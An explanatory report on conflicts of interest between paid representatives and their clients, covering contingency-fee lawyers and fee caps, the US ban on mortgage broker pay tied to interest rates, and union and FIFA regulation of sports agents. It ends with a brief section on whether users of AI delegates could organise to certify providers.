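The lawyer can steer the client toward settling without lying. Calandrillo and colleagues point out that she could describe the same case either as having a 60% chance of winning nothing or as having a 40% chance of winning something, and that a client who hears the first version is more likely to settle. The client has the right to decide whether to settle, but to decide well he needs to know roughly what the case is worth, and the lawyer is usually the person he would ask.

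### Caps on fees

By 2005, fifteen states had limited contingency fees, typically to about 33% or 40%, according to Watanabe. Reformers have recently sought much stricter caps in California, Colorado and Nevada, as Engstrom and Holland-Stergar report in *Competition and Contingency Fees* (2026).

A fee cap gives the client more of any given settlement but makes the conflict of interest worse. If the law limited the fee in the first example to 20%, the client would net $48,000 from the $60,000 offer instead of $40,000. But the lawyer's share of the expected verdict would fall to $20,000, which only just covers the cost of a trial, so she would do better to accept any settlement, however small, than to go to trial. If the defendant realised this and cut the offer below $50,000, the client would be worse off than before the cap.

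Watanabe simulated a 20% cap on contingency fees in the Florida disputes. Lawyers dropped more claims and filed fewer lawsuits, and the combined gain for lawyers and clients fell by about 13%. Clients would not necessarily lose overall, because they would also keep a larger share of what remained.

Evidence from actual caps on contingency fees conflicts with parts of the simulation. Cases end sooner under a cap in the simulation, but Helland and Tabarrok's results suggest that they take longer, perhaps because caps push some clients towards hourly lawyers. Watanabe also reports that Danzon and Lillard (1983) found lawyers less likely to drop claims where the law capped their fees. One explanation is that lawyers under a cap reject doubtful cases at the start, so they have fewer to drop later. The simulation begins after the client has found a lawyer, so it would not capture this.

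Engstrom and Holland-Stergar find that fee caps have led lawyers to turn away people with good claims, and they expect people who are already disadvantaged to suffer most. People who can't find a lawyer don't benefit from the lower fee.

### Closing statements

Engstrom and Holland-Stergar agree with supporters of fee caps that lawyers do not compete on price. Fee percentages have changed little over time and are nearly the same for good and bad lawyers. In a sample of 500 injury lawyers' websites, only 4.4% gave any information about the usual fee. Clients also give little thought to the fee, because they may never owe it and, if they do, the lawyer will deduct it from the recovery long after they sign. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar compare injury lawyers with real estate agents, whose commissions are similarly uniform.

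Despite uniform fees, the same article finds that injury lawyers make, on average, little more than lawyers who bill by the hour. But when everyone charges a third, lawyers compete for the best cases instead of on price, and Mnookin shows how this can waste talent. Suppose a top lawyer could win $3 million on an easy case, where an average one would get $2.7 million, or $2.4 million on a hard case, where an average one would get $300,000. The easy case pays her $1 million and the hard one $800,000, so she has a reason to take the easy case even though she adds far more value to the hard one.

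Engstrom and Holland-Stergar want policymakers to give future clients information from closing statements rather than impose caps. Lawyers draw up these statements when a case ends, showing what the client recovered and how much of it went to the lawyer. With enough of them, an injured worker could compare what lawyers had obtained for people with similar injuries, and a lawyer who regularly settled claims cheaply would find it harder to attract clients.

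The proposal suits the problem better than a cap does, since it does not reduce the lawyer's reward for holding out. It would also give clients some of what insurers already know about past settlements. However, a closing statement cannot show what verdict a settled case would have received, so a low average might mean that a lawyer gives in too easily or that she takes difficult cases. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar recognise that lawyers could game the figures by changing which clients they accept. Lawyers would then be most likely to turn away people with uncertain claims, as they would under a cap.

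## What happened when mortgage brokers were paid for higher interest rates, and after the ban?

A mortgage broker finds a home loan for a borrower, usually by choosing among several lenders. Until 2011, a broker in the United States could collect both a fee from the borrower and a payment from the lender, called a yield spread premium, which was larger if the borrower accepted a higher interest rate. A broker who kept the premium therefore earned more when the client's loan was more expensive, whereas a seller's real estate agent earns slightly more when her client gets a better price.

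Some borrowers still benefited, because a broker could put the lender's money towards the borrower's closing costs. But borrowers could not easily tell whether the broker had done this, and in a government experiment, disclosing the premium led some people to choose the more expensive loan. Since April 2011, federal rules have banned broker pay that depends on the loan's interest rate. The ban was still in force in October 2026, although lenders expected the government to loosen it.

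### How a higher rate paid the broker

Suppose a borrower qualifies for a thirty-year loan of $200,000 at 6.0%, which costs $1,199 a month. The broker arranges the loan at 6.5% instead. The borrower's payment rises by $65 to $1,264, and the lender pays the broker, say, $4,000.

The lender can afford this because investors pay more for a loan with a higher rate. The extra payments come to about $23,400 over thirty years. An investor who wanted a 6% return and was sure of receiving all of them would pay about $10,800 for them today. In practice, the higher rate is worth much less because many borrowers sell the home or refinance within a few years, which ends the extra payments.

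Whether the borrower loses depends on what the broker does with the $4,000. Suppose the broker's normal charge for arranging the loan is also $4,000:

| Arrangement | Interest rate | Borrower pays the broker | Lender pays the broker | Broker earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premium | 6.0% | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Broker credits the whole premium to the borrower | 6.5% | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
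| Broker credits half | 6.5% | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Broker credits nothing | 6.5% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |

In the second row, the premium lets the borrower pay the broker over time, which suits someone who is short of cash or expects to move soon. Dividing $4,000 by $65 a month suggests that she gains if she leaves within about five years.

The full calculation gives nearly the same answer because it adds two effects that roughly cancel out. After five years at 6.5%, the borrower has paid $3,902 more, and she also owes $1,113 more because she pays off the principal more slowly at the higher rate. But she has had the use of the $4,000 since she took out the loan. If that is worth 6% a year to her, the credit leaves her better off as long as she sells or refinances within about four years and nine months.

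If the broker credits the borrower with half the premium, she comes out ahead only if she leaves the loan within a little over two years. If the broker credits her with nothing, she loses money from the first payment.

### Who kept the money

Supporters and critics of these premiums mostly disagreed about which row of the table described the typical loan. Supporters said that lenders were helping borrowers spread out their closing costs, and critics said that lenders were paying brokers to overcharge. Jackson and Burlingame (2007) observed in *Kickbacks or Compensation* that people had argued about the premiums in federal courts and before Congress for a decade, but that few academics had seriously examined whether the premiums harmed borrowers.

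The size of the premium doesn't show who kept the money. A $4,000 premium is harmless in the second row and very expensive in the fourth. Researchers need to know the broker's total earnings on each loan, from both borrower and lender, and then compare similar loans with different premiums. If each extra dollar from the lender reduced the borrower's payment to the broker by a dollar, brokers were passing on the full benefit. If it reduced that payment by 40 cents, they were keeping the other 60.

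Even this comparison could mislead. A borrower with irregular income might need more of the broker's time, and might also prefer to pay the broker through a higher rate because she has little cash. Her loan would then have both a large premium and high broker fees, even if the broker had not taken advantage of her.

Some evidence suggests that brokers charged borrowers as much as they could. According to a brief by the Center for Responsible Lending (2005), an advocacy group, Jackson's research found that African American and Hispanic borrowers paid brokers more than other borrowers did. Premiums would not have created this gap if they had only moved an ordinary fee from the closing costs into the interest rate. But differences in the size or difficulty of the loans could also explain the gap, so it is stronger evidence of overcharging if the loans were similar.

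According to the same brief, the average borrower probably never understood how much the broker was earning. That is plausible, because a mortgage has at least two prices. One broker might offer 6.5% with no closing costs, and another 6.25% with $2,500 in closing costs. The better offer depends on how long the borrower will keep the loan, so comparing only the monthly payments or only the closing costs can be misleading.

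A broker had to credit most of the yield spread premium to a borrower who compared both interest rates and upfront fees across brokers, or lose the loan. The broker could keep more if the borrower looked at only one of those prices or asked only one broker. So the people who lost most from these premiums were probably those who most needed a broker's help.

### The experiment with disclosure

In July 2002, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a new disclosure to tell borrowers what brokers earned, including any yield spread premium.

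Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested the proposal in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, a study for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency. They showed the costs of two hypothetical loans to more than 500 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. The controlled experiment tested how information about the broker's pay affected participants' judgement of the loans.

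The disclosure confused people and made them worse at choosing. A significant proportion chose a loan that was more expensive than the alternative. The disclosure also substantially biased people against brokers' loans, even when those loans cost the same as a direct lender's or less.

The bias arose partly because the proposal treated two kinds of seller differently. As Inman (2004) explained, a lender that deals directly with the public can charge the same interest rate as a broker and earn as much from it, but would not have had to disclose those earnings. Suppose a broker and a direct lender both offer a loan at 6.5%. The broker's closing costs are $3,000 and the direct lender's are $3,500, so the broker's loan is $500 cheaper. But the broker's form also lists a $4,000 payment from the lender. The 6.5% rate already reflects this payment, but a borrower could easily mistake it for an extra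 charge and conclude that the broker's loan costs $3,500 more.

Lacko and Pappalardo preferred to help borrowers compare the costs of loans. If a borrower can see that one loan is $500 cheaper than another with the same rate, she doesn't need to know what anyone earned from it. HUD later withdrew its proposed reforms after objections from Congress, consumer groups and businesses.

The experiment is good evidence against that particular disclosure, since the participants had all been through the process recently and the researchers controlled what they saw. It is weaker evidence against telling borrowers about broker pay in general. Participants chose between two loans, but a real borrower might have only one offer and no other total cost to compare it with. Learning that the lender is paying her broker $4,000 for a higher rate might prompt her to ask for a lower one. Brokers might also behave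 differently if they knew that clients would see the payment, and an experiment with hypothetical loans could not measure that.

A disclosure that applied equally to brokers and direct lenders might have caused less bias, but it would have been hard to write because a direct lender receives no separate payment for a higher rate. The lender's gain from the higher rate is part of what it earns from holding or selling the loan.

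### From disclosure to a ban

After the housing crash, regulators moved from requiring disclosure of the payments to banning them. The Federal Reserve's 2009 proposal covered mortgage brokers, lenders' own loan officers and anyone else who arranged loans for the lenders that funded them, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CRL urges fed to ban mortgage kickbacks* (2009). The Center for Responsible Lending wanted a stronger rule, saying the payments had cost consumers billions of dollars and fuelled the lending that caused the crisis.

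Evidence about brokers' earnings cannot by itself show that the premiums caused the crisis. The total that lenders paid in premiums would exaggerate the harm, since some of the money replaced fees that borrowers would otherwise have paid. Showing that a borrower overpaid for a loan also does not show why she later defaulted. But the case for a ban required only that the premiums rewarded brokers for arranging worse loans and that borrowers had trouble noticing.

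The Federal Reserve adopted its rule in 2010, and it took effect in April 2011. Congress passed a similar ban in July 2010, in section 1403 of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the same act created, then took over the rule and published a revised version in February 2013. That version took effect in January 2014.

The main restrictions are in sections 1026.36(d) and (e) of Regulation Z, which implements the federal law on disclosing the cost of credit. They apply to "loan originators", a term that includes brokerage companies, individual brokers and lenders' loan officers.

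- **No pay based on loan terms.** Nobody may pay an originator an amount that depends on the interest rate or any other term of the loan, apart from the amount borrowed. The rule also bars pay based on a proxy for a term.
- **No pay from both sides.** If the borrower pays the originator directly, nobody else may pay the originator for the same loan. A brokerage that the borrower pays can still pay its own employee.
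- **No steering.** An originator may not guide a borrower to a loan because it pays the originator more than another available loan would, unless that loan is in the borrower's interest.

The first restriction covers more than interest rates because other terms can also make a loan worth more to an investor and worse for the borrower. A penalty for early repayment, for example, discourages a borrower with a high rate from refinancing.

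A proxy is a factor, other than a loan term, that consistently varies with a loan term and that the originator can change. Suppose a lender sells its thirty-year loans to investors, keeps its five-year loans, and pays its loan officers more for the loans it sells. Whether a loan is sold is then a proxy for its length, and a loan officer can earn more by persuading borrowers to choose thirty years. Paying a higher commission in a state where loans usually have higher rates doesn't use a proxy, because the originator can't change the property's location.

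### What the ban leaves in place

An originator can still earn a fixed percentage of the amount borrowed, with a minimum or maximum fee in dollars. Lenders can also pay by the hour, pay a flat amount per loan, or reward originators for the number of loans they arrange or for how well borrowers repay.

The borrower can still take a higher rate in exchange for lower closing costs, which was the useful part of the old arrangement, but the credit now belongs to the borrower. If the broker earns 2% of a $200,000 loan, she gets $4,000 whether the rate is 6.0% or 6.5%, so she has no direct financial reason to recommend one over the other.

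The broker still has a reason to recommend a larger loan, since a 2% fee rises by $400 if the client borrows $220,000 instead of $200,000. That incentive is much weaker than the old premium, which could have earned her $4,000 more for raising the rate half a point on a $200,000 loan. She also earns nothing if the client keeps an existing mortgage or decides not to borrow, so she has a reason to recommend refinancing even when it brings the client little benefit. A flat fee would remove her incentive to recommend a larger loan, but she would still have an incentive to close a loan.

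Different lenders can also pay a broker different percentages. Suppose lender A pays her 2% of any loan and lender B pays 2.5%. She earns $5,000 instead of $4,000 by sending a $200,000 loan to lender B. Neither percentage depends on the loan's terms, so only the ban on steering applies. That ban is harder to enforce than the ban on pay based on loan terms. A regulator can find a forbidden pay scheme in a company's documents, but to identify steering it has to judge whether a particular loan was in the borrower's interest.

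To make that judgement easier, the regulation lets a broker satisfy the steering rule by getting offers from a significant number of the lenders she regularly works with and showing the borrower three options for each type of loan that interests him: the lowest interest rate, the lowest rate without certain risky features, and the lowest origination fees and points. She must believe in good faith that he is likely to qualify for them. The borrower can then compare loans, which the disclosure of a broker's pay didn't enable him to do. But the options needn't include loans from lenders the broker doesn't work with.

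### What it would take to measure the effect

The ban removed brokers' direct reward for a higher interest rate. Its effect on what borrowers pay is harder to work out, because the ban stops brokers from charging uninformed clients more and from charging well-informed clients less.

Suppose that before the ban, a broker earned $6,000 from each of five clients who did not shop around and $3,000 from each of five who did, an average of $4,500. After the ban, she chooses a standard rate of pay that comes to $4,000 a loan. The clients who did not shop around save $2,000 each, those who did pay $1,000 more each, and the average falls by $500. If the standard pay came to $5,000 instead, the average would rise by $500, although the clients who did not shop around would still save $1,000 each.

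Average prices could therefore rise or fall, depending on how strongly brokers compete over their standard pay. A smaller difference in what the same broker earns from similar borrowers would be a more reliable sign that the ban was working. A researcher who looked only at the average could miss a large transfer from skilled shoppers to everyone else.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would also be hard to interpret. The housing crash had already eliminated most of the riskiest lending, and interest rates were changing for many other reasons. The ban applied to the whole country at once, and to lenders' loan officers as well as brokers, so there is no obvious unaffected group to compare against. The Bureau's revised rule took effect in January 2014, the same month as new federal requirements to check that borrowers could afford their loans, so any later reduction in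 credit could be due to either.

A better study might compare companies that used to pay their staff more for higher rates with companies that already paid a fixed percentage. If the ban mattered, prices should have changed more in the first group. The two groups would have to be otherwise similar, but companies that paid staff to raise rates probably also attracted different customers.

Lenders complain mainly about two side effects. One is that a percentage fee may not cover the cost of arranging a small mortgage. At 2%, a broker earns $1,600 on an $80,000 loan and $8,000 on a $400,000 loan, though the smaller loan might take as much work. A minimum fee of $3,000 would solve the broker's problem, but the borrower would then pay 3.75% of the $80,000 loan.

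The other complaint is about competing offers. Suppose a broker who would earn $4,000 on a loan learns that a rival has offered the client the same loan for $500 less. She would rather earn $3,500 than nothing, and the client would be happy to stay with her, but the rule generally doesn't let her cut her pay to match the offer. Peter Idziak, a lawyer for mortgage companies, says this puts the first broker at a disadvantage, because a second broker can look at her estimate and quote a lower price.

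Barring brokers from cutting their pay has a real cost, and clients who bargain bear much of it. But allowing such cuts would not help clients who never ask. Brokers could set a higher standard fee and offer discounts only to people with a competing offer, which would recreate some of the old price differences. The effect of allowing discounts would depend on whether the standard fee rose.

### Attempts to loosen the rule

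The Bureau has considered changing the rule several times. In 2019, according to HousingWire, it planned to consider two narrow exceptions, one allowing different pay on loans from state housing agencies and the other letting lenders reduce an originator's pay after a mistake. It was not planning to let originators cut their pay to match a competitor. The Bureau opened another review with *Regulation Z's Mortgage Loan Originator Rules Review* (2023), which asked for public comments as part of a legal process that considers the burden of regulations on small businesses.

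A much larger change seemed possible in June 2025. The Bureau sent five early-stage proposals to the White House for review, and only the one on originators' pay was marked for rescission, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CFPB Post-Crisis Mortgage Loan Pay Rule Eyed for Trump Rollback* (2025). The Bureau planned to consider removing all or part of the "discretionary" provisions, and to ask for information before drafting anything. Consumer Finance Monitor (2025) reported that the Bureau had scheduled the first notice for July 2025 but had not issued it by mid-September.

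Removing those provisions would not make the old premiums legal again. Section 1403 itself bars pay that varies with the loan's terms, other than the amount borrowed, and only Congress can repeal it. An industry lawyer quoted in *LO Comp Rule Compliance Crucial in Spite of CFPB Pullback* (Clark, 2025) warned that rescinding the rule would not fully free mortgage companies from its requirements.

By July 2026 the plan had slowed. The Bureau's new agenda listed a possible rescission of the rule and a review of its "limiting effects on price competition" as long-term projects. The Bureau said it was planning the review because it believed the rule "may limit some practices" that could reduce costs and increase competition. National Law Review's *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) noted that the rescission had been at a more active stage the year before, and suggested that removing large parts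 of the mortgage rules might be losing favour.

Trade groups want different changes. In May 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked the Bureau to let originators reduce their pay to compete (*CHLA renews LO comp reform calls, urges other changes*, Mortgage Professional, 2026). The Community Home Lenders of America would go further, keeping the restrictions on payments between companies but lifting them from what a company pays its own employees (*CHLA Uses Trump Mortgage Order To Renew Push For LO Comp Reform*, National Mortgage Professional, 2026).

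The second proposal carries a greater risk for borrowers. If a lender could pay its loan officers more for loans with higher rates, the officers would have the same reason as the old brokers to recommend those loans, even though no money passed between companies. Section 1403 would be an obstacle, since it makes no general exception for a lender's own employees. Allowing brokers to reduce their pay to match a documented competing offer would be a smaller change. The broker in the earlier example could then match the $500 discount without being rewarded for raising the rate. Broker advocates also warned in 2025 that removing the restrictions altogether could bring back steering.

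None of these changes had happened by mid-October 2026. Sexton (2026), in *Industry disappointed CFPB hasn't done more on LO comp, TRID*, reported that the head of the Mortgage Bankers Association told its annual convention the pay rule "isn't long for this world", but expected the details to take months. Brian Johnson, the nominee to lead the Bureau, was awaiting a full Senate vote. Idziak was telling his clients they still had to obey the rule, although some competitors appeared to be ignoring it.

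Borrowers may have lost some protection even though the rule has not changed. The Bureau started only one public enforcement action of any kind in the year to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026), though it still listed mortgages among its priorities. A lender that illegally pays its staff for higher rates can attract loan officers from companies that follow the rule, and borrowers cannot easily tell which kind of company they are dealing with.

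## How are sports agents regulated, and does it protect athletes?

A sports agent negotiates an athlete's contract with a team, and often sponsorship deals. In the big American leagues, athletes regulate agents through their unions. The union decides who may work as an agent, limits the fee, writes the contract between agent and player, and sends their disputes to an arbitrator. In other parts of sport, the rules come from legislatures or from sporting bodies that the teams or colleges belong to.

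The union rules deal directly with several conflicts of interest that home sellers and injured people still have to manage alone. It is much less clear whether players end up with more money, because there seems to be no good estimate of how agents, or limits on their fees, affect athletes' pay.

### What is left to negotiate

League rules determine much of an athlete's pay before the agent starts work. In the NBA, the top American basketball league, a salary cap restricts each team's total spending on players, a maximum contract limits what it can pay a star, and every player is guaranteed a minimum salary. A rookie scale sets the pay of players chosen in the first round of the draft, in which teams take turns picking new players.

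Suppose a star's salary is capped at $50 million a season, and several teams would pay that much. An agent who charges 4% would receive $2 million a season without having raised the salary. He may be worth some of that money if he chooses the right team or negotiates an option for the player to leave early, but his fee would be the same if he did neither.

The National Basketball Players Association (NBPA), the players' union, limits what agents can charge first-round rookies. The rookie salary scale guarantees each of these players 80% of a set figure, and under the union's current regulations (NBPA, 2025), the agent can charge 4% only on pay above that guarantee. If the figure is $5 million and the player signs for $6 million, the agent may charge $80,000 instead of the $240,000 that 4% of the full salary would be. (The agent may instead charge whatever the rules allow for a rookie on the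 minimum salary.) Nearly all first-round picks sign for 120% of the figure, the most the scale permits, so the agent may have done little bargaining even for the $80,000.

### Where the agent's interests differ

An agent with two clients on one team may have to bargain for one at the other's expense. If the team has $20 million left to spend and wants both players, a 4% fee brings the agent $800,000 however the team divides the money between them. He might favour the player who is more likely to switch agents, or the one whose friends he hopes to sign. A lawyer who settles two clients' claims with one insurer for a single sum has the same problem. The NBPA bans nearly every activity that creates even a perceived conflict, but it expressly allows agents to represent teammates. Banning that too would be hard on players, since the most experienced agents have clients on many teams.

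Coaches and team executives hire agents too. An agent who represented a general manager would be bargaining against one of his own clients whenever he negotiated for a player on that team. The NBPA forbids this, but lets a colleague at the same agency represent the manager as long as the player is told. The agency still collects both fees, much as a real estate firm does when one of its agents represents the buyer and another represents the seller.

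In international football, agents have openly taken money from both sides of a transfer. When Paul Pogba moved from Juventus to Manchester United in 2016, he and his new club each paid his agent, Mino Raiola, according to Fox Sports' *FIFA eyes transparency with new constraints on soccer agents*.

Agents also spend money to get clients. A young player who accepts a $50,000 loan from an agent may be choosing him for the money, and will find it harder to leave afterwards. The basketball players' union (NBPA) used to ban monetary inducements in general terms, but its rules now name loans and advances, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *The NBPA Amends Its Agent Regulations*. Agents also may not pay a player's relatives for a recommendation, and if they pay a recruiter, the player has to sign a form disclosing it. The baseball players' union (MLBPA) is more relaxed about small gifts. In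 a memo to agents, it raised the limit on equipment that an agent can buy for each player from $2,000 to $3,000 a year, partly because equipment companies were sponsoring fewer players.

An NBA player can dismiss his agent at any time, which protects the player but gives the agent a reason to favor a long contract while he still has the client. Suppose a player can take $40 million over four years, or $8 million for one year and then try for a better deal. At a 4% fee, the long contract is worth up to $1.6 million to the agent, assuming he keeps his fee on a deal he negotiated even if the player later dismisses him. The short one brings him at most $320,000, and a rival may handle the next negotiation. The long contract could still be right for a player who worries about injury, so the player would find it hard to tell whether the agent's advice was honest.

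### How players' unions regulate agents

American labour law makes a union the exclusive bargaining representative of everyone in its unit, including for wages, so a players' union could in theory negotiate every salary itself. Instead, it bargains for the general terms and delegates individual negotiations to agents it has certified, an arrangement the NBA has accepted in its agreement with the players. Under the NFL and NFLPA's *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*, the football players' union alone decides how many agents to certify and on what grounds to remove them. An agent can lose his certification for missing the annual seminar or going too long without negotiating a contract.

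This power depends entirely on the union's legal status as the players' bargaining representative. The football players' union, the NFLPA, began certifying agents in 1983, though most observers thought the system ineffective in its first years. In 1989 the union gave up its bargaining status and lost its authority over agents, so it could make no progress on stricter rules until it regained that status in 1993. Ross (2020) notes that this status lets the union regulate agents but not the financial advisers who manage players' savings. The union set up a voluntary registration scheme for financial advisers in 2002.

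The three unions' documents set these terms, among others:

| | Basketball | American football | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | At most 4%, or 2% for a season on the minimum salary | At most 3%, with 1.5% as the default | No fee on pay the player never receives |
| Entry | A degree or relevant negotiating experience, a background check and an exam | An exam, an annual fee and liability insurance | Application fee of $2,500 |

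The football fees date from 2016, when the union's leaders kept the 3% maximum but lowered the standard contract's starting fee to 1.5% (NBC Sports, *NFLPA drops standard fee on representation agreement*). The NFLPA's *Becoming an Agent* lists the exam and insurance requirements.

Some of the NBPA's rules are more useful than the fee percentage itself. An agent earns his fee only as the player receives his salary, unless the player chooses to pay early. If a team drops the player halfway through a contract and stops paying him, the agent loses income too, so he has some reason to press for guaranteed pay. The agent can charge for deferred salary only on its present value. At a 5% interest rate, a 4% fee on $10 million due in ten years falls from $400,000 to about $246,000, so the agent has less reason to advertise a large total that the player won't receive for a decade.

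Every agent must also give each client and the union a yearly statement listing separately what he charged for salary negotiations, sponsorships, managing money and other advice. The separate figures help show whether an agent accepted 2% on the salary and recovered the difference by charging more for sponsorship deals. The rules forbid this when he does it knowingly to get around the cap. The player or the union can audit his books, and a player who leaves is entitled to his files.

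Agents and players must take their disputes to an arbitrator, generally within thirty days of learning about the problem. Arbitration is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but thirty days is not long for a player who has just begun to suspect his agent.

### What the caps do to pay

A fee cap saves money for a player whose agent would otherwise charge more. On a $5 million salary, a 1.5% fee costs $75,000 and a 3% fee costs $150,000. But the lower fee also halves what the agent earns from each extra dollar of salary, so extra work has to raise the salary twice as much to be worth his time. The player loses little from this if league rules have already fixed his salary, but he loses more if his value is uncertain and careful bargaining could raise it.

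The NBPA's two rates can reward an agent for negotiating a raise that leaves the player worse off. Suppose a player's minimum salary is $2 million. His agent may charge 2% of that, or $40,000. If the agent persuades the team to add $10,000, he can charge 4% of the whole salary, or $80,400, and the player keeps $30,400 less than he would have on the minimum. The player doesn't gain until the raise exceeds about $41,700. The player can avoid this by agreeing to a lower percentage with his agent in advance, but the rules don't require it.

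Researchers would have trouble measuring any of this. Nearly every NFL player has an agent, and the few who negotiate for themselves are unlikely to be typical. A star who would earn the league maximum either way loses little by not having one. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore reflect differences between the players more than the value of an agent. Because the caps apply to a whole league, there is also no obvious comparison group within it.

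The fee rules offer two possible tests. One could compare the fees and contracts of NFL players who hired an agent shortly before the default fee fell to 1.5% with those of players who hired one shortly after. And if NBA agents put their own fees first, there should be unusually many contracts just above the minimum salary, in the range where the raise goes to the agent. The unions hold much of the data these studies would need, because agents have to send them the representation agreements.

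For now, the best evidence that the rules work is that they forbid the right things. This doesn't show how often agents break them or how often the unions notice. The NBPA amended its regulations in 2025 partly because players had reported problems with inducements, loans and the repayment of training expenses, so the earlier rules had not been enough.

### College athletes and public law

No union certifies agents for American college athletes, even though these athletes have been able to earn money from their names and images since 2021, and colleges have been able to pay them directly since 2025. A college player who pays an agent 15% of a $200,000 deal pays $30,000, compared with $6,000 at the NFL's maximum rate. Some of the difference may reflect the work of finding small deals, but he has no organisation to tell him what other players pay.

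Federal and state laws give student athletes some protection. The federal Sports Agent Responsibility and Trust Act of 2004 forbids agents to recruit them with false promises or gifts, and requires agents to warn them in writing that signing could end their eligibility for college sports. Most states have also adopted a version of the Uniform Athlete Agents Act, which requires agents to register and gives athletes 14 days to cancel a contract, but neither law caps agents' fees.

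Legislators wrote these laws when college athletes were supposed to be amateurs, and the laws in large part protect the college's interest in keeping players eligible. Colleges can sue an agent whose violations harm them. College athletes get much less help than professionals in finding out whether a 15% fee is too high or whether their agent also represents their coach.

In August 2019 the NCAA, the colleges' national association, opened its own certification programme for agents who advised basketball players on whether to enter the professional draft. A month later the NBPA wrote on behalf of agents it had certified to say they would not take part. The letter's main objection was that the process would make it harder for students to get competent representation. The agents had an obvious interest in avoiding a second regulator, but their objection had merit, because a college that wants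 its best player to stay another year is a poor judge of who should advise him about leaving.

### FIFA's fee cap in court

FIFA, which governs football worldwide, has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Its Football Agent Regulations, adopted in December 2022, require agents to hold a licence, for which they sit a 20-question multiple-choice exam. An agent may represent both a player and the club signing him if both agree in writing, but an agent for the selling club can't represent anyone else in the deal.

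FIFA's *FAQ & How to contact us* lists the caps on agents' fees. An agent for the player or the buying club can charge at most 5% of the player's pay if it is $200,000 a year or less, and 3% if it is higher. An agent acting for both can charge twice as much. The selling club's agent can charge at most 10% of the transfer fee, the amount the buying club pays for the player.

If a player moves for a transfer fee of $50 million and will earn $5 million a year for four years, his agent can charge at most $600,000, while the selling club's agent can charge $5 million. FIFA's rules make an agent choose between these clients. This gives agents a strong financial incentive to represent the club, which is odd for regulations meant partly to protect players.

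The cap came into force on 1 October 2023 and lasted three months. After a court in Dortmund issued an injunction, FIFA suspended the affected provisions worldwide on 30 December, according to the 2026–27 guidance from the FA (2026), English football's governing body. The main European transfer windows had closed before the cap began, and FIFA suspended it just before they reopened in January, so there is almost no evidence of how it would affect fees or wages.

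Tribunals disagreed about whether the cap was legal. According to Clifford Chance (2023), an English tribunal ruled against it in 2023, finding that it was plainly a decision to fix prices and had no justifiable connection to the abuses FIFA complained of. Lewis explains in *Football Agents Regulations* that the tribunal saw the rules as an agreement between clubs, which buy agents' services. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears disputes over sporting rules, accepted the cap.

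In July 2026 the European Union's highest court gave FIFA much of what it wanted, but the national court in Mainz, Germany, still has to decide whether the disputed rules are justified (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA’s rules relating to agents*, 2026). According to White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* (2026), the judges held that the cap was not anticompetitive by its nature, because agents can still compete below the limit. They also thought it a suitable way to prevent conflicts and protect inexperienced players, provided that no milder rule would work as well.

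The judges held that correcting an information advantage can't justify a cap, because a purely economic aim isn't enough to restrict competition in this way, though economists would probably give it as their main reason for regulating agents. FIFA has to rely instead on ethics and the protection of inexperienced players. According to Mondaq's *The FIFA Football Agent Regulations Under Scrutiny By The Court Of Justice*, the Mainz court must also check whether disclosure or informed consent could replace the ban on representing several parties.

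The court objected to two of FIFA's other rules. One barred other agents from approaching a player who had an exclusive agent until the last two months of that agent's contract, while the existing agent could renew at any time. The court found that this gave existing agents an unfair advantage. English football, which is outside the EU, still has a similar rule. The other rule would have let clubs, players and agents see the details of every deal, including what each agent earned. The judges thought that anonymous totals would be enough and that sharing the full details breached data protection law. A player could learn from totals what agents usually charge, but not which agents charge less.

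In its response, FIFA emphasised that the cap and other key rules "can be justified", which is a weaker claim than a finding that they are justified. It planned to invite agents to talks on a compromise before a new transfer system begins in January 2027.

American unions have avoided most of this trouble. In a 1981 case about theatre agents, the US Supreme Court held that labour unions' exemption from antitrust law covers their regulation of agents, because agents' fees affect what workers take home. The incentives also differ, because NBA players who set a low cap pay the fees themselves and suffer if good agents leave, while clubs that set one may benefit if players have weaker representatives.

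### The union has interests of its own

A players' union is itself a representative, and its interests can differ from an individual player's. An agent may not negotiate a deal that would unduly limit the NBPA's rights under its group licensing agreements, through which the union sells the use of many players' names and images together. Suppose a video game company offers a star $3 million for exclusive use of his image, while his share of the group deal is $100,000. The rule protects income that all players share, and most probably gain from it, but the star doesn't, and his agent can't fight the union over it.

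The law also divides an agent's loyalty. *Contract Advisors* (Deubert, Cohen and Fernandez Lynch, 2016) says that under federal labour law, NFL agents act for both the players and the union. This usually makes no difference, since both want higher salaries. It could matter if a player wanted to accept less than the union thought his position was worth, because teams can cite a low salary to argue for paying the next player less.

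Rookies have the most reason to complain. The union negotiates the rookie pay scale before they join, so they have no vote on it, and under a salary cap the money saved on rookies can go to veterans. Even a loyal agent can do almost nothing about this.

The NBPA also chooses the arbitrator who hears disputes over its decisions to refuse or remove agents, which might reasonably worry an agent who criticises the union's leaders. It accepts no liability for the conduct of the agents it certifies. Players can at least vote for different union leaders, while home sellers don't get to vote on who sits on a real estate licensing board.

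### Could users of AI delegates organise in the same way?

In the NBA, players set the standards for their agents through their union. A new player has never hired an agent and would otherwise know far less than the one he hires, but his union has read thousands of contracts. People who use AI delegates will be in much the same position as a new player, and an organisation that collected their experiences could judge a provider better than any single user could.

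A union's rules for agents would need some changes to cover AI delegates. The NBPA certifies only individuals and refuses applications from companies, because individuals do the negotiating and can be struck off. For an AI delegate, the users' organisation would have to certify the provider and each version of its product, and check again after an update. Trials with real purchases would be more useful than exams. The yearly fee statement would still work well if it also listed what the provider received from shops and advertisers.

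A users' group would struggle to enforce its decisions against AI providers. An agent whom the NBPA rejects can't work, because teams have agreed not to deal with him, but a provider rejected by a users' group could keep operating. The group would be closer to the football union's register of financial advisers, which had no such power behind it. Honest providers would take on the burden of joining, while dishonest ones could stay out and hope that users don't check the register.

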